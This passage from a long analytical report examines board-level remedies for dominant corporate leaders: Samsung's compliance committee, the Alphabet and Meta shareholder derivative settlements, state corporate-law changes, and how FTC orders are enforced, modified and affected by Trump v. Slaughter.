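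The committee has outlasted its original purpose and is now in its fourth term. *이찬희 삼성 준감위원장 "국민 기대 부응해야 지속가능"…노사 상생 강조* (권, 2026) quotes the committee's annual report, in which its chair wrote that many people had expected it to be temporary. For several years Lee had a further reason to keep it, because he faced a separate criminal case over a merger of two Samsung companies. The Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal in July 2025, but Samsung still renewed the committee in February 2026.

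Its influence over Lee remains limited. He left the board of Samsung Electronics in 2019 and became the company's executive chairman in 2022 without rejoining it, so he leads the company without a board vote or the formal duties of a director. *준감위 '3선' 이찬희 위원장, '대표이사 이재용·노조 안착' 과제로* (서, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the committee's chair was again urging him to take a board seat, advice he can ignore indefinitely.

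A better test of the committee's independence began in November 2026. *이재용 이해상충 예외없다…삼성 준감위원장 "주주환원 유보 논란 검토"* (박, 2026) reported that the committee would examine a possible conflict between Lee's interests and those of Samsung Electronics' other shareholders. The company had put off until January a decision on how to return 55 to 75 trillion won to shareholders. Lee's mother had arranged to give him shares worth about 2.6 trillion won, with an expected tax bill of 1.56 trillion won. The tax depends on the share price between 12 September and 12 January, so a 10% lower price would save him roughly 156 billion won.

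Samsung had announced the January date in August, before the gift became public, and nobody has shown that his tax bill influenced the choice of date. But an investment firm asked for an independent review, and the committee's chair agreed to look at the records of how the board had handled the conflict. An outside body is well placed to do this review, because directors would otherwise be reviewing their own conduct.

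### What each arrangement could stop

| | Microsoft | Tesla | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Court judgment after a contested hearing | Court-approved settlements with Musk and Tesla | Agreements between the committee and group companies |
| Who chose the overseers | Microsoft's board | Tesla's board; SEC staff could object to the lawyer | Samsung recruited the first chair |
| What they could stop | Dismissal of the compliance officer | Musk's written statements on listed subjects | Nothing directly |
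| How long it lasted | Eight and a half years | Three years for the bar on chairing; no fixed end for the approval rule | No fixed term; still operating |
| Easiest way around it | Withhold technical details from directors | Publish without asking | Act through an office or company outside the agreements |

Tesla's lawyer had the strongest formal power of anyone in these cases but apparently the least success in using it. The lawyer could refuse a tweet only if Musk submitted it, and a tweet takes seconds to publish. An approval rule should work better for decisions that need many people's cooperation, such as mergers or product launches, because employees can refuse to proceed until they see the approval. Microsoft's technical committee could not block anything, but its engineers could test the faulty documentation without waiting for anyone at Microsoft to volunteer it.

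Microsoft's board committee never faced a public fight with a dominant leader, so its record is hard to compare with Tesla's. Gates owned about 12% of the company in 2002, and his shares carried no extra votes. Neither he nor Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, openly defied the judgment. A committee with the same powers might have done much worse under Musk.

Of the three, only the Tesla settlement bound the company's dominant figure personally. Because Musk had signed it, the SEC could take him to court when he ignored the approval rule, without first showing that Tesla's directors had failed. At Samsung, Lee was a defendant in a criminal case, but the agreements with the compliance committee bound only the companies. Microsoft's judgment placed its duties on the company and its compliance officer. The SEC's 2019 motion cost Musk no money, but within about two months it led to a list of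 the subjects that needed approval, something Tesla's own committee had not produced.

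## Winning board changes through shareholder suits: Alphabet and Meta

Shareholders won the 2020 and 2025 changes to Alphabet's board through derivative suits, without an order from any regulator. Meta's shareholders used the same kind of suit to challenge the company's 2019 FTC settlement, and got more money for the company but less reform than Alphabet's shareholders did.

### From a request for records to a judgment

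The second Alphabet case took more than four years and went through the usual stages:

1. Shareholders ask for records. Between February and October 2021, two public pension funds asked Alphabet for board documents about possible antitrust violations. One fund serves Detroit's police and firefighters, the other the employees of Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Alphabet handed over almost 2,000 pages, including minutes and committee presentations, according to Scott+Scott's *Motion for Attorneys’ Fees and Expenses* (2025). Scott+Scott is the funds' law firm.
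2. They file a complaint. On 3 December 2021 the funds sued Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Sundar Pichai and other current and former directors.
3. The two sides negotiate, usually with a mediator. Alphabet's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) records three full-day sessions with a retired federal judge between December 2022 and September 2024. Both sides then asked him to propose a figure for compliance spending, and they accepted it in March 2025.
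4. They agree on a fee for the shareholders' lawyers. They leave this until last so that the lawyers cannot trade weaker terms for a bigger fee.
5. A judge reviews the deal twice. The first review looks for obvious defects, as Scott+Scott's *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement* (2025) explains. The company then notifies its shareholders, and after hearing any objections the judge decides whether the deal is fair.
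6. The judge sets the fee, which can be lower than the one the two sides agreed.

Many derivative suits fail soon after the complaint, because shareholders can bypass the board only if asking it to sue would be futile. The Delaware Supreme Court restated the test in 2021, in a case about an abandoned plan to issue new Facebook shares. For each director, a judge considers whether that person gained personally from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacks independence from someone who gained or faces such liability. If at least half the directors meet at least one of these conditions, the suit can go ahead.

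Alphabet argued that the pension funds could not pass this test. No judge ruled on this, because in April 2022 the two sides agreed to pause the suit while antitrust cases against Google continued, and they kept extending the pause until they settled.

The funds' lawyers got much of their bargaining power from other people's cases. Scott+Scott told the court that parallel government action had not contributed to the outcome, but that is hard to accept, because the firm relied on more than 1.1 million pages that Google had first produced for the Texas Attorney General and on testimony from several antitrust trials. By the time the two sides signed the settlement in May 2025, courts had found Google liable in cases about search, advertising technology and its app store. The funds' lawyers still had to connect those violations to the directors, which was a separate and difficult task.

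A company can also appoint a special litigation committee of independent directors to investigate the claims and decide whether the company should pursue, settle or drop them. If the committee asks a Delaware court to dismiss a suit, the judge checks the committee's independence, its good faith and the basis for its conclusions under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), and may then apply the court's own judgment. Alphabet's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2020) shows that the company acted through such a committee in the earlier case.

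In the 2025 case, one law firm represented both Alphabet and the directors accused of harming it, and the board approved the settlement. Nine of the ten directors Alphabet nominated for re-election in 2026 had been defendants. The settlement may still have been good for the company, but the board's approval is weak evidence of that.

### Alphabet in 2020: misconduct and executive pay

In 2018 The New York Times reported that Google had agreed to pay $90 million to Andy Rubin, who created its Android phone software, when he left in 2014. Google had investigated an employee's claim that he coerced her into a sex act and found it credible. Rubin denied the allegation.

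Shareholders sued over this and other exit payments to executives. They also alleged that a board committee had rubber-stamped stock grants to Rubin, according to the Superior Court of California, County of Santa Clara's *Order After Hearing on October 22, 2020* (2020). If it had, the directors had failed at one of their own jobs, and the shareholders had a strong argument for changing how the board worked as well as how Google treated its staff.

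The settlement did both, and The D&O Diary separated its changes to employment policy from its governance measures in much the same way:

| Term | Board-level? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to board committees' charters | Yes | They change what directors must oversee |
| Reports to the board on investigations of executives | Yes | They change what directors are told |
| Advisory council on diversity, equity and inclusion | Only its reporting duty | The council sits outside the board but reports to a board committee |
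| $310 million over ten years | No | Management spends the money |
| No forced arbitration of harassment claims | No | Workplace policy |
| No severance for people fired for misconduct | No | Workplace policy, though it limits what directors can approve |

The reports on executives are probably the most useful of these terms, because a pay committee that knows about an investigation cannot later say it approved a generous exit package without knowing about it. The severance rule helps by taking the decision away from directors who might want a valuable executive to leave quietly.

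The council got more attention. It included outside lawyers and a retired judge, and it was to report quarterly to the board's leadership development committee, according to Insurance Journal's *Alphabet Settles Suit Over Executives’ Exit Pay, Coverups Linked to Sexual Misconduct* (2020). Pichai, the chief executive, was also a member, which may have helped the council get things done but made it a poor source of independent information about him.

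*Alphabet to fund $310 million diversity initiative to settle sexual misconduct lawsuit* (Abril, 2020) described the money as a commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. In February 2025 Google told employees that it would stop setting targets for hiring people from underrepresented groups and would review its other diversity programmes. It cited court decisions and presidential orders that affected it as a government contractor.

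The board committee still has "inclusion" in its name, and Alphabet's *Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee* charter still gives it oversight of inclusion, workplace safety and culture. But there seems to be no public account of whether the council still meets or how much of the money Alphabet has spent. Spending at an even pace would have reached about $155 million by late 2025.

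Google's change of policy did not by itself cancel its court-approved commitment. The company could perhaps comply by moving money from programmes for particular groups to training open to everyone. But the shareholders who sued would have trouble showing a breach without figures on its spending, and their lawyers have already been paid. The settlement could have required Google to publish each year how much it spent, and on what, at almost no cost.

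### Alphabet in 2025: the risk and compliance committee

The 2025 settlement went further in changing the board's structure. The complaint alleged that Alphabet's leaders had let Google break antitrust law for years, and it linked some of the conduct to named senior executives. One allegedly negotiated with Facebook to stop it from endorsing a method of selling advertising space that threatened Google's business.

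Alphabet agreed to split its audit and compliance committee in two. The audit committee kept the accounts, and a new risk and compliance committee took over regulatory matters. This is a real change in directors' work, because one committee no longer has to divide its meeting time between antitrust and the accounts.

The settlement contains little about the new committee's powers. The committee must receive periodic updates on the main risks and, by spring 2027, one on how Alphabet is carrying out the reforms. It can ask for more. Almost everything else depends on the charter, which the board adopted on 22 October 2025.

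Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee charter requires at least four meetings a year. It lets members investigate with full access to the company's records and staff. The charter of Meta's current audit and privacy committee no longer includes this power. Managers responsible for risk at Alphabet can also approach the committee directly at any time.

However, Alphabet's board can remove a committee member whenever it likes. Members lack the two-thirds vote that protects some of Meta's directors, and changing the committee doesn't require amending the certificate of incorporation. The settlement's governance terms also don't require an outside assessor, so the committee relies on managers unless it hires its own advisers.

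The committee's members are Roger Ferguson, who chairs it, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. Ferguson and Washington were defendants in the suit, though they denied wrongdoing and no court found any. The shareholders won a committee but no say over who would sit on it, and most of the first appointments went to people they had accused of poor oversight. Experienced directors may, however, understand the problem better than newcomers would.

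Two management bodies support the committee:

- The Trust & Compliance Council includes several senior vice presidents who report directly to the chief executive. It meets at least four times a year, discusses high risks and helps the board committee monitor Google.
- The Trust & Compliance Steering Committee consists of vice presidents from across the company. It meets at least six times a year and refers matters up to the council.

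The two terms will shape much of what the directors hear, though neither is a board-level term. That influence is a weakness if the most senior managers are breaking the rules. The settlement partly addresses this by preserving other employees' ability to report to the board committee.

Most of the governance terms are guaranteed for only four years after final approval, although the spending figure covers ten. From September 2029, the board could apparently merge the two committees again. Alphabet might keep the new committee anyway, as Samsung has kept its own long after Lee's trial.

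In his letter in Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement, board chair John Hennessy presented the committee as an improvement in governance and linked it to the issues raised by generative AI. He did not mention the lawsuit. The committee's charter does not mention AI, and it excludes any risk that the full board or another committee oversees directly. The committee could therefore examine an AI product, but the board could also choose to oversee AI itself.

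### Judge Lin's questions about the $500 million

Neither side had much reason to attack the settlement, because the defendants wanted to end the case and the shareholders' lawyers wanted approval and a fee. The serious scrutiny came from Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco.

In *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing*, Lin (2025) noted that the remedy did not obviously fit the complaint. The shareholders had accused the board of ignoring warnings, but the new committee seemed designed to ensure the board received them. Her objection is a good one, since a director who ignored a warning in the old committee could ignore it in the new one too. The best answer is probably that a dedicated committee would have to discuss the warning and keep minutes, which would make its inaction easier to prove in a later suit.

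She also asked which reforms Alphabet already had. Alphabet's *Defendants’ Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) conceded a good deal:

- The board committee was new.
- Alphabet had begun creating the management bodies after the suit started.
- It had developed many of the compliance processes from about 2022.
- It had already changed its rules on internal chat messages, which Google used to delete after 24 hours by default, even when they might be evidence.

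Alphabet argued that it should still get credit for reforms it made while the suit was pending, because otherwise companies would have a reason to delay useful changes until they had signed a settlement. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't show that the suit caused each change. Alphabet acknowledged that it might have adopted some of them anyway, and said they were also a response to new regulation around the world.

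The largest question was whether the $500 million was new money. Alphabet confirmed that it was a minimum for total spending, not an addition to existing budgets. It said it could not easily give a baseline because it did not track compliance spending centrally. Lin replied in the *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that it "strains credulity" for a company to promise such a sum without any estimate of what it already spent. At the hearing on 8 July, she said the figure had looked pretty good to her until she thought about the company's history (transcript, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

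The estimates later appeared in the lawyers' own request for fees. Alphabet had spent $11 million on regulatory readiness in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. Scott+Scott added these up to $129 million and wrote that the settlement dwarfed them, but this compares three years of spending with ten. The yearly figures look very different:

- The settlement guarantees an average of $50 million a year if Alphabet takes the full ten years.
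- Alphabet averaged $43 million a year from 2022 to 2024.
- In 2024 alone it spent $78 million, or 56% more than the guaranteed average.

If Alphabet would have spent less than $500 million over the decade without a settlement, the settlement adds the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing.

| Spending without the settlement | Ten-year total | Extra money from the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the 2022 level | $110 million | $390 million |
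| Stays at the 2022–24 average | $430 million | $70 million |
| Stays at the 2024 level | $780 million | None |
| Stays at the 2024 level for three years, then falls to the 2022 level | $311 million | $189 million |

The third row seems the most realistic starting point, since spending was rising quickly and Google's regulatory problems were not going to end soon. On that assumption, Alphabet would reach $500 million in about six and a half years without any extra spending. That would meet its commitment, because the settlement allows "up to" ten years. The commitment may be even easier to meet because it covers "global compliance efforts", which sounds broader than the regulatory readiness measured in the baseline figures.

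There are two reasons not to dismiss the money altogether. First, some of the 2024 spending may have been a one-off cost of preparing for new European laws, as Alphabet suggested, so it may not be a fair guide to later years. Second, a minimum is most useful when a company loses interest, as in the last row of the table. Alphabet's best argument to the court was that its spending would be discretionary without the settlement. The guarantee is still small compared with Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion, which is roughly $50 million every hour and a quarter.

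The $500 million therefore probably did more to protect against future cuts than to provide new funding. A settlement meant to raise spending could have set the minimum as an addition to the 2024 figure, or required at least that figure every year.

### The fee, the judgment and what Alphabet gave up

The shareholders' lawyers asked for $80 million, to come from the insurance that covers claims against Alphabet's directors and officers. One of them, Geoffrey M. Johnson, valued their time at more than $34 million at their hourly rates (*Declaration of Geoffrey M. Johnson*, 2025). Lin asked how many of those hours they had spent reading documents from other people's lawsuits or attending the trials in those suits (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing*, 2025).

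*Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that she approved the settlement on 30 September 2025 but awarded only $37 million in fees. The lawyers had wanted 16% of the $500 million spending commitment and received 7.4%. The award was close to the value they had put on their time, so they earned little extra for the size of the commitment. This gives lawyers in later cases less reason to negotiate for an impressive total that the company would spend anyway.

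Lin entered final judgment on 22 October, the day the board adopted the new committee's charter. Her court kept the power to interpret and enforce the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025).

In return, Alphabet and its shareholders gave up all claims against the directors and officers arising from the events in the complaint, including claims not yet discovered. The settlement does not require Page, Brin or any other defendant to pay Alphabet anything. Lin wanted every shareholder to be able to object because the release affected them all. The two sides had proposed accepting written objections only from people who had held Alphabet stock since October 2020. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Preliminarily Approving Settlement and Providing for Notice, as Modified* (2025) removed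 that limit and required the company to post the complaint, the settlement and the hearing transcript online.

### Meta: did directors overpay the FTC to protect Zuckerberg?

Shareholders sued Meta's leaders in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users. By the time of the trial, they were making two main accusations. The first, a claim under the *Caremark* test, was that directors had failed to make Facebook obey the 2012 FTC order. The second was that directors had agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion, more than the company needed to, so that the agency would not pursue Mark Zuckerberg personally.

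The overpayment claim was unusual because it treated the FTC's record fine as an injury to Facebook's shareholders. It was also a loyalty claim, because directors may spend the company's money to settle a case but not to buy personal protection for the person who controls their seats. According to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*, the board approved the deal on 12 June 2019, which was also the cut-off date for the release that protected Facebook's officers and directors.

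Some of the public evidence helped the shareholders. Facebook itself had told a court in 2020 that the fine was far larger than the FTC could have won at trial, and Chopra believed that the agency could have charged Zuckerberg. But the size of the payment does not prove that the directors had a bad motive, because the settlement also spared the company years of litigation and gave it a broad release of its own. A reasonable board might have paid a great deal for both. To win, the shareholders would have needed to show what the directors thought the company would get for the money.

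The trial could have produced that evidence. It opened on 16 July 2025 and was the first on *Caremark* claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* (2025) reported that the two sides settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. So no judge has decided whether Facebook overpaid.

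The terms became public in November. Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) reported that the deal needed approval from Judge Kathaleen McCormick. The court had approved it by April 2026, according to *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta* by Scott+Scott, the firm that represented shareholders in both the Meta and Alphabet suits.

The $190 million is large for a derivative suit but less than 3% of the damages originally sought, which Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) put at $7 billion or more and KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* put at $8 billion. Insurers, not Zuckerberg and the other defendants, paid the settlement. Companies normally buy this insurance for their directors, so Meta had in effect helped fund its own recovery through its premiums.

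Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* summarised the governance terms as stronger privacy oversight and better protection for whistleblowers. But the settlement kept the merged audit and privacy committee that Meta had created a month before the trial, and it let Zuckerberg remain chair and keep all his votes.

Meta already had a privacy committee because of the FTC order, which left its shareholders fewer obvious reforms to demand. Their claims had also survived a motion to dismiss and reached trial, so they could hold out for cash. Alphabet's shareholders settled before any ruling on their claims and took reforms that the company would fund. The cases show that board-level terms compete with money in these negotiations, though two cases cannot establish a pattern. A shareholder who mainly wants a better board may have to accept a smaller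 payment, and the lawyers have to be willing to work for a fee based on reforms that are hard to value.

### How Delaware and its rivals have narrowed this route

Both suits began under rules more favorable to shareholders than the current ones. Delaware amended its corporate law in March 2025, after several companies, including Tesla, had moved their legal home elsewhere. The amendments did not apply to suits already pending on 17 February 2025. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amendments in early 2026.

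The amendments limit which records shareholders can get on request. They can normally see board and committee minutes, the materials directors received for their decisions, recent financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. They usually can't get emails or text messages at this stage unless the company lacks formal records or the shareholder meets a demanding standard of proof.

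Shareholders could probably still start a suit like the one against Alphabet, because that suit drew heavily on minutes and presentations. Minutes that never mention a major risk can even help shareholders, as they did in the Blue Bell ice cream case. Shareholders would find it much harder to show that directors learned of a problem informally, or approved a payment for a reason they did not write down. A company also has some incentive to put less in its minutes, although directors who do so lose evidence that they were paying attention.

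The amendments also protect more deals that benefit a controlling shareholder. If a properly informed committee of disinterested directors approves such a deal in good faith, shareholders generally cannot win damages over it. A buyout of the public shareholders also needs their approval to get this protection. The law presumes that directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock-exchange rules, and shareholders need substantial, specific facts to overcome the presumption. A future board in Facebook's 2019 position could use this procedure to approve a settlement that protected its founder. The *Caremark* duty has not changed.

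The new definition of a controlling shareholder covers anyone who has a majority of the votes, the right to elect most of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus power over the business equivalent to a majority holder's. Zuckerberg clearly qualifies at Meta. At Alphabet, Page and Brin have a majority together but only about a quarter of the votes each, so shareholders would have to prove an agreement or understanding between them to show that they are controllers. The original complaint against Alphabet treated both men as controllers.

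Texas has gone further, and since May 2025 has let listed companies bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than a set share of the stock, up to 3%. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold. Tesla, which had moved to Texas the year before, adopted the full 3% almost immediately.

Three per cent of Meta's 2.54 billion shares would be about 76 million shares. At an illustrative price of $600 each, they would cost around $46 billion, many times the entire portfolio of either pension fund that sued Alphabet. By contrast, the investor who challenged Musk's 2018 pay award in Delaware owned nine Tesla shares when he sued. Large asset managers own enough to qualify, but they rarely bring derivative suits against companies in which they hold long-term stakes.

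Defenders of such thresholds argue that someone with nine shares has almost no stake in the company, and that lawyers seeking fees drive many suits. Lin's decision to cut the Alphabet fee shows that the concern about fees is reasonable. But a judge can reduce a fee and still let a good case continue, while a 3% threshold stops good and bad cases alike before anyone has looked at the evidence.

Nevada, another rival, instead restricts access to records. Only holders of at least 15% of a company's shares have a general right to inspect its financial books, and most listed companies don't have to allow even that.

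A founder with enough votes can choose among these rules. Moving a company's legal home usually takes a board proposal and a majority of the votes, which Zuckerberg has at Meta. In February 2025, in a case about TripAdvisor's move to Nevada, the Delaware Supreme Court held that judges should normally defer to a board's decision to relocate when no particular lawsuit is pending or expected. A move can make later suits much harder to bring, though it does not erase claims over earlier conduct. Shareholders who still have bargaining power could ask for a term that bars the company from changing states or adopting an ownership threshold while the other reforms last.

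## Enforcing, changing and ending an order

The penalty for breaking a board-level term depends on which document contains it. A company that violates an FTC order can face civil penalties, and one that violates a court judgment can be held in contempt. If a company breaks a derivative settlement, the shareholders who brought the suit can file a motion to enforce it.

### Who can go to court

| Proceeding | Who can start it | What a judge can order |
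|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty suit over an FTC order | Justice Department; the FTC, if the department does not sue within 45 days of being notified | A fine for each violation, and an injunction |
| Contempt of a court judgment | The party that obtained the judgment; occasionally the judge | Fines until the company complies, compensation, punishment for wilful defiance |
| Motion to enforce a derivative settlement | The shareholders who sued; the defendants | Performance of the promised terms |

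The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) lists a recent example of each of the first two. In September 2025 the government sued Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit information about businesses, for violating a 2022 FTC order. It filed an agreed settlement the same day, and the court entered it in January 2026. In the contempt case, the FTC's own lawyers filed a motion in December 2025 against a payment processor, Cliq, and two individuals over a 2015 judgment that limited the kinds of business they could serve. Five months later the judge held them in contempt and ordered $6.5 million in compensation.

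Users cannot start any of these proceedings, because they are not parties to the orders and courts have long held that private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act. They can sue under other laws. Facebook's users did so over Cambridge Analytica and won a $725 million settlement, but that suit gave them no right to complain to a judge if the privacy committee stopped meeting.

An individual shareholder is in nearly the same position. A breach of an FTC order may help a shareholder bring a new derivative suit against the directors, but the shareholder cannot enforce the order. Under a derivative settlement, only the named plaintiffs can readily return to court, and anyone else would need the judge's permission to join the case. At Alphabet, that leaves enforcement mainly to two pension funds whose lawyers have already earned their fee. The funds sued on Alphabet's behalf, but Alphabet is unlikely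 to report its own failures to carry out the reforms.

The judge must also have kept authority over the settlement. Judge Randolph (2025), in *United States v. Facebook, Inc.*, restated the rule that a federal court can enforce a settlement if its order retains jurisdiction over the agreement or incorporates the agreement's terms. Otherwise, a breach is an ordinary contract dispute, and the injured party may have to start a new lawsuit, perhaps in a state court.

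### What a breach would cost

The FTC Act counts each day of a continuing failure to obey an order as a separate violation. Suppose Meta left its privacy committee empty for a year. At the current maximum of $53,088 a day, the penalty would be

365 × $53,088 ≈ $19.4 million.

That is about an hour of Meta's revenue in 2024. Violations that affect users can add up to billions, but a company has only one board, so a fine alone would be a poor deterrent against breaking a board-level term.

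Even the number of days a violation lasted is open to argument in some cases. In *ITT Continental Baking* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a company that had bought other businesses in breach of an FTC consent order remained in violation for as long as it kept them, so the daily penalties applied. An empty committee seat looks like a similar continuing violation. But if shareholders wrongly removed a director, Meta could argue that the breach lasted only a day.

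An injunction would matter more than the fine because a judge could order the company to fill the seats by a certain date and impose heavy contempt fines if it did not. But contempt requires a clear breach, and judges will not punish a company whose reading of the order was reasonable. The SEC ran into this difficulty in 2019, when its contempt motion against Musk ended in a rewritten approval rule.

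### The attempt to change Meta's order

To add terms to a final order, rather than enforce existing ones, the FTC uses Section 5(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it modify the order if facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it. The agency starts a show-cause proceeding by telling the company what it wants to change and why, and the company has 30 days to answer. If the answer raises substantial disputes about the facts, the FTC must hold a hearing. The company can challenge the outcome in a federal appeals court.

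Meta's case has moved far more slowly:

1. On 3 May 2023 the FTC issued its show-cause order, alleging that Meta had violated the 2020 order and children's privacy law. Besides the limits on minors' data and the freeze on new products, it proposed wider rules on facial recognition and users' consent. Meta would also have had to report breaches of its own commitments.
2. On 31 May Meta asked Judge Kelly to stop the proceeding. He ruled in November that he had no jurisdiction.
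3. Two days after that ruling, Meta filed a second suit, arguing that the proceeding was unconstitutional. Judge Randolph Moss refused to halt it in March 2024, and an appeals court turned down an emergency request later that month.
4. On 1 April 2024 Meta answered the show-cause order, 11 months after receiving it. The docket in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) shows that the agency had granted six extensions.
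5. On 10 January 2025 the commissioners decided that Section 5(b) allowed them to modify the order. They did not decide whether Meta had violated it or whether the new terms were justified.
6. On 16 May 2025 the appeals court reversed Kelly and sent Meta's first challenge back to him. He paused the case from August to December.
7. In February 2026 Meta renewed its request for an injunction, and the government opposed it in April.
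8. At a hearing in November 2026, Meta's lawyer told Kelly that his court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, as reported in Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Meta's constitutional suit has been on hold since June 2025. None of the new terms the FTC proposed more than three and a half years ago binds Meta. Yuan and Swift (2026) note in *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* that the proceeding could end with a ban on using minors' data to target advertising or train AI.

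Meta's extensions and the unclear status of Attachment A each caused some of the delay, but the FTC had also proposed extensive changes. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya voted to start the proceeding but questioned whether the limits on minors' data were closely enough connected to the original order and the alleged violations. A narrower proposal might have given Meta less to dispute, although Meta would still have objected to any change the FTC made without its consent.

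### Can only the court change the terms?

The appeals court held that the privacy rules are part of Kelly's 2020 order. Meta therefore argues that the FTC cannot change them, because an agency "may not modify a final judgment entered by an Article III court" (a federal court whose judges serve for life). MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data* also quotes the company's complaint that the proceeding deprives it "of the forum for which it bargained". The 2020 order partly supports that complaint, because it kept the court's jurisdiction over the order's "construction, modification, and enforcement".

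The government answers that the settlement also produced an administrative order, which the FTC issued on its own docket under its own statute. In the brief that MLex quotes, the government places judicial review "thereafter in the court of appeals", so Meta could seek that review only after the FTC had finished.

The 2025 appeals ruling left both positions open. It established that Kelly has jurisdiction, but not that his jurisdiction is exclusive. The same privacy rules could exist in two orders at once. In that case, the FTC could add duties by itself but could not remove any. If it banned the use of minors' data, Meta could obey the ban and still comply with the court's version. If it relaxed a rule, the court's version would still bind Meta.

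That reading is simple, but it gives Meta little for its $5 billion beyond the release of past claims. Meta argues that no company would pay so much for a settlement the other side could rewrite. The FTC replied that the release is unchanged, that the agency must meet the legal test before it modifies anything, and that Meta's experienced lawyers knew about Section 5(b) when they signed. This reply is convincing about the risk Meta accepted in dealing with the agency, but less so about the court order, which the commissioners expressly declined to discuss because the appeal was pending.

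The two sides also disagree about whether Section 5(b) covers consent orders. Meta says it applies only to orders that follow a hearing, and a consent order is by definition issued without one. The commissioners pointed out that the power covers orders issued under "this section", meaning all of Section 5, and that another part of Section 5 expressly mentions consent orders. Their argument is stronger, because if consent orders fell outside Section 5, it would be hard to explain where the FTC got the authority to issue them.

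Meta's stronger argument is that the 2020 documents omit a sentence from its 2011 agreement with the FTC. In that sentence, Facebook accepted that the resulting order could be "altered, modified, or set aside" in the same way as other FTC orders. According to the FTC's transcript of the November 2024 hearing, Bedoya asked why the 2011 consent should not still apply. Meta's lawyer, James Rouhandeh, replied that the new order replaced the old one and that the omission must have been intentional. The commissioners concluded that the 2020 order replaced the earlier order but left the agreement behind it in force. They added that a party does not give up a statutory right by staying silent. That answer is reasonable, but the FTC's power to change an order that both sides expect to last for decades should not depend on a sentence in a document from 2011.

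Meta's last objection is that the FTC is in effect punishing a violation, which only a court may do. The commissioners agreed that only courts can impose penalties or find contempt, but said they were only considering the order's future terms. That distinction holds as long as the FTC imposes no fine. A freeze on all new products would come close to a penalty, since it could cost Meta far more than most fines.

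If Kelly rules for Meta, the government could still ask him to change the terms himself. Under *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), it would normally have to show that circumstances had changed significantly and propose terms suited to the new circumstances. That is harder than persuading the commissioners that the public interest requires a new term, and the judge, unlike the commissioners, would have no stake in the agency's original proposal.

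### How long an order lasts

Facebook's order runs for 20 years from April 2020. The term restarts if the United States or the FTC files a complaint in federal court alleging that the company violated the order. For example, a complaint filed on 1 June 2030 would move the end date from April 2040 to June 2050. The government does not have to win first, and a settlement filed with the complaint does not prevent the extension. But if the court dismisses the complaint or finds no violation, and that result survives any appeal, the original end date applies again.

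The 2023 proceeding did not restart the order's 20-year term, because the FTC opened it on its own docket rather than in federal court. Meta could therefore spend a fifth or more of that term arguing about whether the FTC may change the order, without extending the term.

Derivative settlements expire much sooner. Most of Alphabet's 2025 reforms are guaranteed until September 2029. Directors are elected each year, so the guarantee for the new committee covers only four annual elections. Shareholders who want more time will have to persuade the board or find grounds for another suit. They usually have less bargaining power than a regulator with a claim for billions, and a board has good reason to resist binding its successors for two decades.

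The drawback of a long term is that technology changes faster than the text of an order. Two clauses in the 2020 order anticipated this by letting Meta and the government agree on changes as technology develops. Meta later cited those clauses as evidence that the FTC could make no other changes. The commissioners replied that parties often write down a power that one of them already has. A drafter who includes such a clause should add that it does not limit any other power to modify the order.

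### Whether enforcement survives a change of government

For 90 years, the FTC had some protection from the president because the law let him fire its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter. Slaughter had dissented from the 2019 settlement. In his letters to them, quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, Trump called their service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities" and did not accuse them of misconduct.

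Slaughter sued and lost. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the limit on firing commissioners is unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor* (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). A president can now dismiss a commissioner for wanting to enforce an order or refusing to drop one.

This matters most for the work the FTC does before a case reaches court. The commissioners decide whether to investigate Meta, whether to accept an assessor and whether to propose new terms. They can also loosen an order, because Section 5(b) lets a company ask for changes too. The FTC has already used that power on board-level terms. Under President Biden, it barred the oil companies Exxon and Chevron from giving board seats to two named executives as a condition of two mergers. In July 2025, under President Trump,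 it set both orders aside after concluding that the original complaints did not make out an antitrust violation. The same month, Trump used his AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, the agency cited the plan when it cancelled a consent order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

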